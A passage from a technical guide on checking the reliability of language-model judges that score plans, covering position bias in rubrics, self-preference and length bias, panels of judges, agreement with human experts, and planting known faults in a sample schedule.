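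One very high percentile is enough to make the risk high. In one case, every judge chose answer A, so counting votes would have made the verdict look completely safe, but the reference answer was B. The first two signs were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48. The third was close to 1 because the preferences were very sensitive to the changes, and it raised the risk to 0.97.

Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time on average. Among the half of the items with the lowest estimated risk, 15% were wrong. When a simpler measure selected the items, based only on how uncertain the panel's average probability was, 17% were wrong, so most of the benefit doesn't require the full method. None of the benchmarks involves scoring plans from 0 to 100.

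The third warning sign is easy to adapt to a single judge. A dispatcher could have the judge score P1 in five different layouts, then ask a person to check the plan if some scores fall above the cut-off and others below.

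## Can there be position bias when only one plan is shown?

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour something because of where it appears in the prompt. In the classic case, a judge comparing two answers picks the first (or the second) too often. Scoring P1 by itself rules out this case because the prompt contains no other plan.

Even with only one plan, the prompt still contains lists. If the rubric describes five scores, the judge picks one description out of five, much as in a multiple-choice test. If the rubric has several criteria, the judge reads them in order and usually scores them in that order too. The judge could favour items in certain positions in either list.

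### Rotating the score descriptions

This bias is hard to detect with an ordinary rubric. A judge that often picks the last of five descriptions may favour the last position, or the answers may deserve a 5. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, from February 2026, separates the two explanations by reordering the descriptions so that each score appears in each position equally often. Each description keeps its number, unlike in the test by Kim and colleagues, which made 1 the best score.

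Suppose a judge rates the technician's lunch venue as 1 (noisy), 2 (some noise) or 3 (quiet). Its choice is between 2 and 3, and it picks whichever comes later in the list. The rotation starts with 1, 2, 3 and moves the first item to the end to make each new order, then repeats the process starting with 3, 2, 1.

| Order in the prompt | Score chosen | Place chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | Last |
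| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | Middle |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | Last |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | Middle |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | Last |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | Last |

Each score appears in each position twice, so a judge that ignored the order and always chose 2 would choose each position twice. This judge chooses the last position four times and the first never. Its average score is 2.5, which converts to 75 on a 0–100 scale. The venue would have scored 100 if only the order 1, 2, 3 had been used, and 50 if only 3, 2, 1 had been used.

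With five scores, the same method produces ten orders, and an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. The study applied this method to six open-weight judges and 2,816 items from four datasets: chatbot replies from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, short stories from HANNA, and news summaries from SummEval. This table gives the results for the news summaries.

| Judge | Chose the first place | Chose the last place |
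|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Gemma-3-27B chose the last position nearly three times as often as the first, GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. Larger models were not always less biased, since Gemma-3-27B was more biased than Gemma-3-12B. The bias also varied with the material. On MT-Bench replies, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 26% of the time and the first 19%.

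### Shorter lists and better prompts

The study repeated the test with two, three and nine levels. It measured the bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the judge chooses every position equally often and 1 if it always chooses the same one. Most judges were least biased with three or five levels. With two levels, Gemma-3-27B had an average V of 0.17, equivalent to choosing one of the two positions about 59% of the time. This bias could also affect verdicts on hard constraints, which have two options, "met" and "not met". However, the levels in the study described quality, so the size of the effect on those verdicts is unknown.

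On stories and summaries, the only datasets tested with nine levels, Gemma-3-27B's V was 0.220 with nine levels and works out at about 0.15 with five, an increase of roughly 50%. Comparing 0.220 with the model's overall five-level V of 0.114 would exaggerate the increase, because its bias was already strongest on those two datasets. A 0–100 rubric with three to five described levels looks safer than one with nine or ten bands.

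Most changes to the prompt did little to reduce the bias. An instruction to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference, and asking for a step-by-step check reduced the bias by only 8%. Writing the levels as prose instead of a list increased it by 21%. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, helped most and reduced the bias by about a third. Changing the temperature had little effect, and more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-OSS-20B's bias on stories fell sharply between low and medium reasoning effort, then rose slightly at high effort.

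### Does the order change which answer wins?

Three of the datasets have four answers to each prompt, so the study could also check whether the order of the descriptions affects which answer scores highest. It compared each answer's average score over the ten rotated orders with its average over ten repeats of the usual 1-to-5 order. The two averages gave different top answers on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

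Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, had a different winner on 21–38% of prompts. A judge can favor the first position on some items and the last on others, so its totals look even while individual scores still change. Ties may also explain some of the changes. At temperature 0, ten repeats in the same order are nearly identical, so they often give two answers the same whole-number score. An average over ten orders can separate those answers by a tenth of a point.

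### Averaging over several orders

The remedy is to score a plan with the levels in several orders and average the results. Three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave, and five gave about 85%. Asking ten times in the same order gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as perfectly balanced ones.

Removing position bias does not always make a judge agree better with people. Compared with ten repeats in the usual order, ten rotated orders clearly raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The gain was mainly for strongly biased judges. It reached 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B on summaries, but was only about 0.02 for GPT-OSS-120B on both stories and summaries.

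Part of the gain probably comes from averaging itself, which produces finer scores. When the study raised the temperature and averaged Qwen3.5-9B's scores for stories, their correlation with human ratings rose from 0.22 to 0.31, even though the position bias stayed the same.

Averaging over three orders also triples the number of calls, so a developer may want to check first whether the judge needs it. The developer could have the judge score 50 plans with the best level first, score them again with the best level last, and then repeat one of those runs. If scores from the two orders agree about as often as scores from the repeated runs, averaging over orders will probably add little.

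Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software shuffles the levels for each item but asks for only one verdict. Each level keeps a fixed value, so code can calculate the score whatever order the levels appear in. Shuffling spreads the bias across the levels over a large batch, but the order can still bias the score of a single plan. In single runs without shuffling, accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 4.6 for Llama-3.1-8B.

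### The order of the criteria

A criterion's place in the list can also change its score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Qwen3.5-9B rated how engaging stories were on a scale up to 5. Its average score was 0.52 points above its usual level when that criterion came first, and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

A judge that passes one test can still fail the other. GPT-OSS-120B chose nearly evenly among the score descriptions, but a criterion's average score differed between its highest- and lowest-scoring positions by an average of 0.25 points for stories and 0.30 for summaries.

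One likely cause is that a model writes its scores one after another, so earlier scores can influence later ones. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score four qualities of a news summary in a single output, with coherence first and consistency with the source article second. The correlation between these two scores was 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.32 for human experts. In a separate test of GPT-3.5, the rank correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' was slightly lower when coherence came last (0.37) than when it came first (0.40). Both models date from 2023.

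Judging each criterion in a separate call removes any effect from the order of the criteria, but it does not necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared this method with judging the whole rubric in one call, using three newer, low-cost models. Switching between the methods changed 24% of verdicts for GPT-5.6 Luna, 12% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Repeating an identical whole-rubric prompt changed 14%, 7% and 12%, so random variation explains only part of the difference. But accuracy clearly differed in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and each method was more accurate in two of those.

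Using separate calls in that test took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. Much of the cost comes from the verdict and explanation that a judge writes for every criterion either way.

Order effects between plans return if a developer puts ten plans in one prompt for the model to score individually. Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that the verdict on an item can depend on its place in the batch, which other items are in the batch, and the order of those items. Taking the majority verdict over nine orders still left 52–60% of the changes in verdicts. Their paper, *Judged in Company*, recommends giving each ambiguous item its own prompt.

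### Score labels and scored examples

The labels on the scores can matter too. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) took an ordinary rubric that lists scores from 1 to 5, then changed their order, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer marked as a 5. This table shows how many scores changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 chatbot responses.

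| Judge | 5 listed first | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference marked 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |

These percentages probably overstate the effects, because they include any scores that would have changed if the judge had been given the original prompt again. A changed score is also not necessarily a worse one, and no set of labels was best for every judge. With Roman numerals, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human or GPT-4.1 reference scores rose slightly on all four datasets, while Qwen3-8B's fell on all four.

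Li and colleagues advise against random orders, which they say tend to make every judge less accurate, but their own results are more mixed. On BiGGen Bench, a random order raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.567 to 0.595 but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 0.534 to 0.516. They tested one score from a shuffled rubric, not the average of several, so their advice doesn't contradict the case for averaging.

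The reference answer usually changed the most scores, but it also gave some of the highest agreement with human ratings. References marked from 1 to 4 were less helpful. DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give other answers scores close to the reference's. If a prompt included P2 as an example of a plan that scores 40, the judge might therefore score too many other plans near 40. Labelling P2 "breaks the travel rule" would show the fault without suggesting a score.

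An old score in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, some prompts described an answer as a revision and included a random earlier score below the pass mark. This lowered the scores from seven of eight judges. The average drop on a 0–5 scale was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, equivalent to 8 and 14 points out of 100. In a follow-up with GPT-4.1 and one summary, telling the judge to ignore the old score did not reduce the drop. If someone repairs P2 and sends it back to the judge, the prompt should leave out the plan's first score.

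### Rubrics with priorities

Shuffling causes a problem if the order of the constraints shows their priority. Suppose the developer tells the judge that faults higher in the list are more serious, and puts feasibility above time order. Under the priority bands used earlier, P2 gets 39 for its impossible drive and P3 gets 56 for its wrong order. Swapping the two constraints would swap their bands, so P2 would get 59 and P3 about 36. Averaged over both orders, P2 gets 49 and P3 gets 46, the reverse of the ranking the developer intended.

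The developer can avoid this by asking about each constraint in a separate call and having code apply fixed priorities. The judge then never receives a list of constraints. The developer can still vary the order of "met" and "not met" between calls without changing the constraint's meaning.

If one call has to cover every constraint, labeling each one with its severity, as suggested earlier, preserves the priorities when the list is shuffled. Lee and colleagues also kept a label on each constraint when they reversed the order in MCJudgeBench, so the list was numbered 3, 2, 1. Those numbers only identified the constraints and did not indicate severity.

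This advice about priorities is based on reasoning, since none of these experiments tested a rubric with ranked constraints. They also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026 on constrained plans. A developer can run a small test by giving the judge P2 and P3 with the constraints in both orders and checking whether the verdicts stay the same.

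## Do judges favour their own plans, or longer ones?

A developer may use the same model to write and judge the technician's plans. *Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to overrate outputs from its own model or model family more than it overrates other outputs. A judge that scores its own model's plans above other planners' plans doesn't necessarily have this bias, because those plans may be better or the judge may be lenient with everyone.

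A judge may score its own outputs higher because it favours them or because they are better, and a raw gap in scores can't separate the two explanations. Of the ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the widest gap between its scores for its own outputs and those for other models' outputs. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's outputs among the best.

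A fairer method keeps the text fixed and changes the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers. They first measured how much more each judge favoured its own family's answers than other families' answers. Qwen had a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi had almost none, but the difference arose mostly because Qwen wrote better answers. They then measured how much more each judge favoured its own family's answers than the other judges did. By this measure, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points.

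### A ratio of false passes

In their April 2026 study of rubrics, Pombal and colleagues measure self-preference with a ratio:

self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

The false-pass rate is the share of unmet criteria that the judge marks as met. "Unrelated" excludes other models from the judge's family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

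Suppose a judge's own model writes plans that break 50 hard constraints, and the judge marks 15 of them (30%) as satisfied. In plans by three unrelated models, it passes 10%, 15% and 20% of the broken constraints, an average of 15%. The ratio is 30 / 15 = 2. Constraints that the plans satisfy aren't counted, so correct passes can't raise the ratio. A judge that passed 60% of every planner's broken constraints would have a ratio of 1, even though it would be far less useful.

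### Twelve judges and criteria that code can check

Pombal and colleagues used 12 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 and OpenAI families as both writers and judges. The models answered IFEval's 541 prompts, which contain explicit instructions such as "no commas", and wrote programs for 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The programming problems had 5,685 tests in total. Each instruction or test became a yes/no criterion, and code determined the correct verdict.

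On LiveCodeBench, 10 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, and for eight of them the whole 95% confidence interval was above 1. This table shows how often six of the judges marked a program as passing a test that it failed.

| Judge | False passes, own programs | False passes, unrelated models' programs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
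| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is as high as 20 mainly because it rarely missed other models' mistakes. It wrongly passed 128 of its own programs' 337 failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of its own failures, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it also passed many failures by unrelated models. GPT-5's 128 mistakes barely affect its overall accuracy of 97%, since they are only about 0.2% of its roughly 68,000 verdicts.

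The 38% still matters to a developer who uses GPT-5 as both planner and judge. Few of the plans would have faults, but the judge would be unusually likely to miss those faults.

The evidence from IFEval is weaker. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most of the intervals included 1. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with an interval of 0.48 to 2.53, based on 7 false passes among only 32 unmet instructions. A developer measuring this ratio for a strong planner would also get a wide interval, because strong planners break few constraints.

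### Subjective criteria and other formats

HealthBench, a medical chat benchmark, uses criteria written by people, and many of the criteria are subjective. Code cannot determine the correct verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judge models instead. They compared each judge's scores with the scores from that vote, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove general leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high and GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high. Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no bias towards itself, and Gemma 3 12B scored itself 2 points too low. A 4.6-point bonus could easily change how two good planners rank.

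The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. For the technician's plan, this suggests being more cautious about a criterion such as "the note to the customer is polite" than about one that sets the length of lunch.

On IFEval, pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than either yes/no criteria or a direct score, possibly because a judge can recognise its own text more easily with another text beside it. Pairwise comparison can also turn a slight preference into a win, as it did in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. The test of the three formats left out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money, so its result may not hold for stronger judges.

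### Newer judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, though not the strongest of late 2026. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model was then shown all eight answers to a question in one prompt, without the names of the models that wrote them. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked the answers. This was not strictly point-wise scoring, because the judge saw the answers together.

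On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked the same answers. All eight did this, by margins from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did.

The scores were less consistent than the ranks. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points above the other judges' average, equivalent to 13 points out of 100. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points below that average, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. Terra probably marks strictly but still favours its own answers. These score gaps don't correct for strictness, so they don't measure how many points self-preference adds.

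Removing the five criteria hardly changed the average advantage, which was 1.22 places with them and 1.26 without. Together with the LiveCodeBench results, this suggests that clear criteria alone will not remove self-preference.

### Recognition, familiar wording and repeated mistakes

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges recognise their own text. Pombal and colleagues had nine open-weight judges guess whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. On IFEval the ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09. This is a correlation, and some other feature of the recognised programs could explain it.

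When Ansari and colleagues added authors' names to the answers on 200 questions, the average advantage fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The names therefore did not create the preference, and if knowing the author were the main cause, adding them should have strengthened it. However, the judges may already have recognised their answers without the names.

Judges may also favour answers from their own model family because the wording is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text, and Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned roughly twice the probability, per token, to answers from their own family. After they controlled for this, the link between sharing a family and supporting an answer shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, because good answers might also be more predictable.

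Pombal and colleagues found less support for this explanation. They looked only at the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge, where familiarity should make little difference. The ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, although it was close to 1 on the other two benchmarks.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that rewriting answers from different models in one shared style reduced self-preference. Putting every plan into the same JSON layout might also reduce it, but would not hide a planner's habits, such as always scheduling lunch at noon.

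A model that repeats its mistakes could produce the same pattern without preferring familiar text. Suppose a model misreads the travel rule when planning and applies it only to the trip to C. It writes P2, which leaves 15 minutes between A and B, then makes the same mistake when judging and passes the plan. A different model might read the rule correctly. The dispatcher has the same problem whether the cause is favouritism or a repeated misreading.

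### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

A strong model will often prefer its own answers because they are correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. They used pairs of answers in which only one was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's own answer was seldom wrong.

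Even the 86% may overstate the bias, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a good solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement as often as its own answer, self-preference could not explain its choices.

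Across 37,448 evaluations, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction, though more remained for some judges. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of winning, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Most of the judges were open models from 2024, and all the tests were pairwise.

The LiveCodeBench ratio already compares how a judge treats its own failures with how it treats other models' failures. But GPT-5's failures may be subtler than those of weaker models. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked at 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude's. This is much smaller than the headline ratio of 20, but the lower end of the interval is still 3.1.

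*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found no significant self-preference overall in its ten judges' rubric scores after controlling for quality, although individual judges differed widely. Self-preference seems to depend on the judge and the task, so a single fixed correction may not suit every judge.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference either. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length first, but Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects after their correction. On IFEval, switching Claude Sonnet 4.5 from default to low reasoning effort raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to 1.56. A larger share of its remaining mistakes may therefore have favoured its own outputs.

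### What a panel of judges can fix

Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. If one of four judges gives its own model's plans 12 extra points and the others give none, the average is 3 points too high. When the panel decides by majority vote whether a plan meets a hard constraint, a single biased verdict can change the result only if the other judges are split.

Pombal and colleagues combined five judges, one from each family, by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's programs was 20.2 when GPT-5 judged them alone and 4.2 when the panel judged them. The panel also reduced the ratio for three of the other four members. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

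The remaining bias may come partly from mistakes that the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of effectively independent votes is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

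The panel's majority verdict was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second set of sentences, the best judge was 84.2% accurate and the panel 77.7%. A panel can be a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. But if all its members overlook P2's short drive, their agreement will make the mistake look more certain.

A panel's membership can also affect the result. Awuni and colleagues replaced a balanced panel with one that had a single judge from the same model family as one of the two models that wrote the answers, and 18.5% of the outcomes changed. Family preference probably doesn't explain all of these changes, because the judges were also very sensitive to the order of the answers.

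For a single planner, the simplest precaution is to use judges from other model families. A developer comparing several planners should, if possible, choose judges from outside all the planners' families. Excluding only the related judge for each plan would give the planners different panels, some stricter than others.

### Do longer answers get higher scores?

In the study of medical answers, Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 0.59 points on the 0–5 scale, or 12 points out of 100, after adjusting for differences between questions, judges and answer-writing models. The extra points may have been deserved, because a longer answer may contain more useful advice and completeness was one of the five criteria. Doctors had not yet rated the answers, so there was no independent measure of quality.

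Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which long medical answers kept high scores even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions. This result is harder to excuse because the extra text could not have helped the person who asked.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the effect of padding from that of content. In some pairs, the longer answer added only filler. A Llama model and two other judges preferred the padded answers, Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. In other pairs, the shorter answer was incomplete, and every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. These were pairwise comparisons, but they show that a preference for longer answers can be a fault when the extra text is filler and sound when it completes the answer.

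*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research that similarly concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. None of these experiments isolates polish, such as confident wording or neat headings, so there is less evidence about its effect on scores.

Self-preference can also increase with length, but not consistently. In the LiveCodeBench test, the self-preference ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs and 5.3 for the longest quarter, perhaps because faults are harder to find in long programs. Ansari and colleagues found less self-preference on longer answers to single questions, but more on longer conversations.

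### Whether criteria reduce length bias

Specific criteria probably reduce both biases. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges marked exam answers using rubrics that listed what a good answer contained and how many points each part was worth. The study found no bias towards longer answers or towards answers from a judge's own model family. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer.

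The medical judges also had criteria, but broad ones, such as how completely an answer addressed the question. A judge can easily mistake a longer answer for a more complete one. The two studies used different judges and tasks, so they don't prove that more specific criteria explain the different results. Still, a criterion like "lists a departure time for every drive" gives a judge less room to reward length than "is thorough" does.

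### Useful detail and padding in a plan

Plans need their own definition of padding, because leaving out detail can make a plan unusable. Here are four additions to P1, the last of which assumes that site B has a locked gate.

| Added text | Useful or padding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Leave A at 10:00 and reach B at 10:30." | Useful | Anyone can check the drive. |
| "This carefully optimised schedule makes the most of the day." | Padding | It changes nothing the technician does. |
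| "All travel times have been checked." | Padding | It offers no evidence. |
| "Ask the customer at B for the gate code before leaving A." | Useful | It prevents a delay. |

A simple test is to delete the text and ask whether anyone would act differently or no longer be able to check a constraint. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes an automatic version for general text, which shortens an answer and has a language model check that its meaning is unchanged.

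A rubric that names the details a plan needs and gives no points for anything else is better than a length penalty, which would favour vague plans. In P2, for example, listing the drives would expose the fault, while a shorter version that gave only the order of visits would hide it. Code that strips out commentary before judging, as suggested earlier, should keep any instructions the technician needs.

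A plan's number of steps is separate from its number of words. An extra visit may serve another customer, but an unnecessary tool call adds cost and another chance of failure. A rubric can check for unnecessary calls with a criterion such as "every call supplies something that a later step or the final answer uses".

### What has been tested on plans

The main experiments on self-preference and length used code, written instructions, medical advice, exam answers and general questions. None used schedules or itineraries, so the effects may be larger or smaller for the technician's plans.

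The asteroid-mining study by del Campo and colleagues offers a little direct evidence, because its four judges had also written the plans. None of them ranked a plan-writer from its own model family first. That is evidence against a self-preference strong enough to decide the ranking, but the sample was small, and a judge can score its own plans too highly without ranking them first.

GPT-4 was poor at checking its own Blocksworld plans in a 2023 experiment, but this doesn't settle the question either. The experiment didn't include comparable plans by other models, so the errors could reflect self-preference or general leniency.

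A developer can test for length bias by having the judge score three versions of the technician's plan P1 several times each: the original, one with the two sentences of padding, and one with the departure and arrival times. The padding should not change the average score, and the times should raise it only if the rubric awards points for them. Adding the same padding to P2 should not make the judge more likely to pass the 15-minute drive.

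## How is a judge checked against experts and known errors?

A developer can have experts assess the same plans the judge assessed and measure how often the judge agrees with them. This works well for matters of taste, such as whether a day is too full. For hard constraints, where each verdict is right or wrong, the developer can put known faults into valid plans and count how many the judge finds.

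### Agreement with travel experts

For TripScore, Qu and colleagues recruited 203 travel specialists, each with at least two years' experience designing trips for clients. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B wrote itineraries for 3,000 requests. Removing itineraries that failed the format and feasibility checks left 1,468 pairs. Three specialists who knew the destination looked at each pair, and each either picked one itinerary or rejected both.

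On average, two specialists gave the same answer 72% of the time, and all three agreed on 59% of pairs. This table shows how often each scoring method agreed with the specialists' majority answer. The ranges cover the models that Qu and colleagues tried with each method.

| Method | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Point-wise judge, ties counted as errors | 43–52% |
| Point-wise judge, ties dropped | 55–62% |
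| Pairwise judge | 54–60% |
| TripScore's mix of code and model scores | 57–61% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so none of these methods predicts experts' choices well. The combined score matched the experts' choices 60.3% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash supplied the model-given part. As a plain point-wise judge, Gemini 3 Flash matched them 51.6% of the time with ties counted as errors and 60.8% with ties excluded. The combined score's main advantage is therefore that it almost never ties. Qu and colleagues also chose its weights to fit the experts' choices, which favors it in this comparison.

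The 95% interval for the combined score runs from 53% to 67%, so small differences between methods near 60% mean little. About 200 pairs would give an interval that wide, so the comparison probably used only a held-out part of the 1,468 pairs.

Qu and colleagues also estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the experts themselves. They assume that each expert gives the right answer with probability r and that mistakes fall evenly on the other two answers:

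agreement between two experts = r² + (1 − r)² / 2

An agreement of 72% gives an r of about 84%. By the same reasoning, they estimate that the combined score is right 69% of the time. This is too high because their formula treats the 60% as agreement with a single expert, when it is agreement with a majority. On the same assumptions, a majority of three experts is right about 96% of the time, which lowers the estimate for the combined score to about 62%.

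### Household plans

*AdaPlanBench* tests models on planning household tasks, such as opening a tight pickle jar without rubber gloves. GPT-5.4 judges which constraints a plan breaks, and the planner learns about some of them and tries again. In a check of 166 turns from 30 attempts, the judge's verdict matched the human majority exactly on 149 (90%) and was off by one constraint on another 12.

These attempts averaged about 5.5 turns, so if mistakes were independent, about 45% of attempts would contain at least one. The 90% figure also doesn't separate false fails from false passes, which have different effects. A false fail makes the planner revise a good plan, while a false pass can end the attempt with a bad plan counted as a success.

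Three other models rate the quality of each plan from 1 to 5. Eight annotators rated 240 final plans on the same eight dimensions, and more than 80% of their ratings were within 1 point of the models' average. But 1 point is a quarter of the scale's range, and a judge that gave every plan a 4 would be within 1 point of any human rating from 3 to 5. Exact agreement was lowest for physical plausibility and effectiveness, the two dimensions that most directly measure whether a plan would work.

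### Checks without experts

A developer without experts can check a judge with answers whose correct scores are known in advance. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, from August 2026, did this with 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Its judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. They gave zero to the empty answer sheet in all 432 gradings, and gave the official answers at least 90% of full marks in 285 of 288 gradings.

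For answers written by models, differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges only 0.2%. When the judges had the official answer, the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper models. Without that answer or the criteria, the intraclass correlation between judges fell from 0.88 to 0.63, and more reasoning effort began to help.

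Most plans have no official answer, so a judge of plans may need more ability than a judge of these exams. The exam study also had no human markers. Its judges agreed with one another and marked the two extremes correctly, but nobody checked their marks for the answers in between.

Tiwari's September 2026 study shows that a highly repeatable judge can still disagree with people. Two such judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored the same 300 answers as nine people, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. Disagreement among the people can't explain this, since the average correlation between two of them was 0.97. Both judges are old, small models, and the answers came from an even older model, GPT-2, so the size of the gap may not apply to newer judges.

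A second model judge is a poor substitute for human raters because model judges share mistakes. Tiwari's two judges had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, higher than either had with the human scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found the same pattern in autumn 2026 with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that picks from a list of permitted answers without writing text. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may reflect rating conventions that the human raters followed but the prompts left out.

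### Planting faults in P1

A judge that gives an empty plan 0 and P1 a high score may still be unable to tell P1 from P2. To test this, the developer can make versions of P1 that each break one rule.

| Rule broken | Change to P1 |
|---|---|
| Fields | Delete the end time of the visit to C |
| Completeness | Delete the visit to C |
| Duration | End the visit to B at 11:45, after 75 minutes |
| Travel | Move the visit to B to 10:15–11:45 |
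| Site hours at A | Move the visit to A to 08:45–09:45 |
| Site hours at C | Move the visit to C to 14:15–15:15 |
| Precedence | Swap A and B, as in P3 |
| Overlap | Move lunch to 12:45–13:15 and leave C at 13:00 |

Each change must break the rule it targets and no other. *CompliBench* (2026), which plants faults in customer-service conversations, warns that some changes only look like faults. If the rule is to offer at most three options, an agent that offers two has not broken it. Similarly, moving the visit to C to 13:45–14:45 makes the day longer but still meets the 15:00 limit. A change can also break too many rules. Delaying the visit to A until 11:15 would break the rule on its start time as well as the rules on order and overlap.

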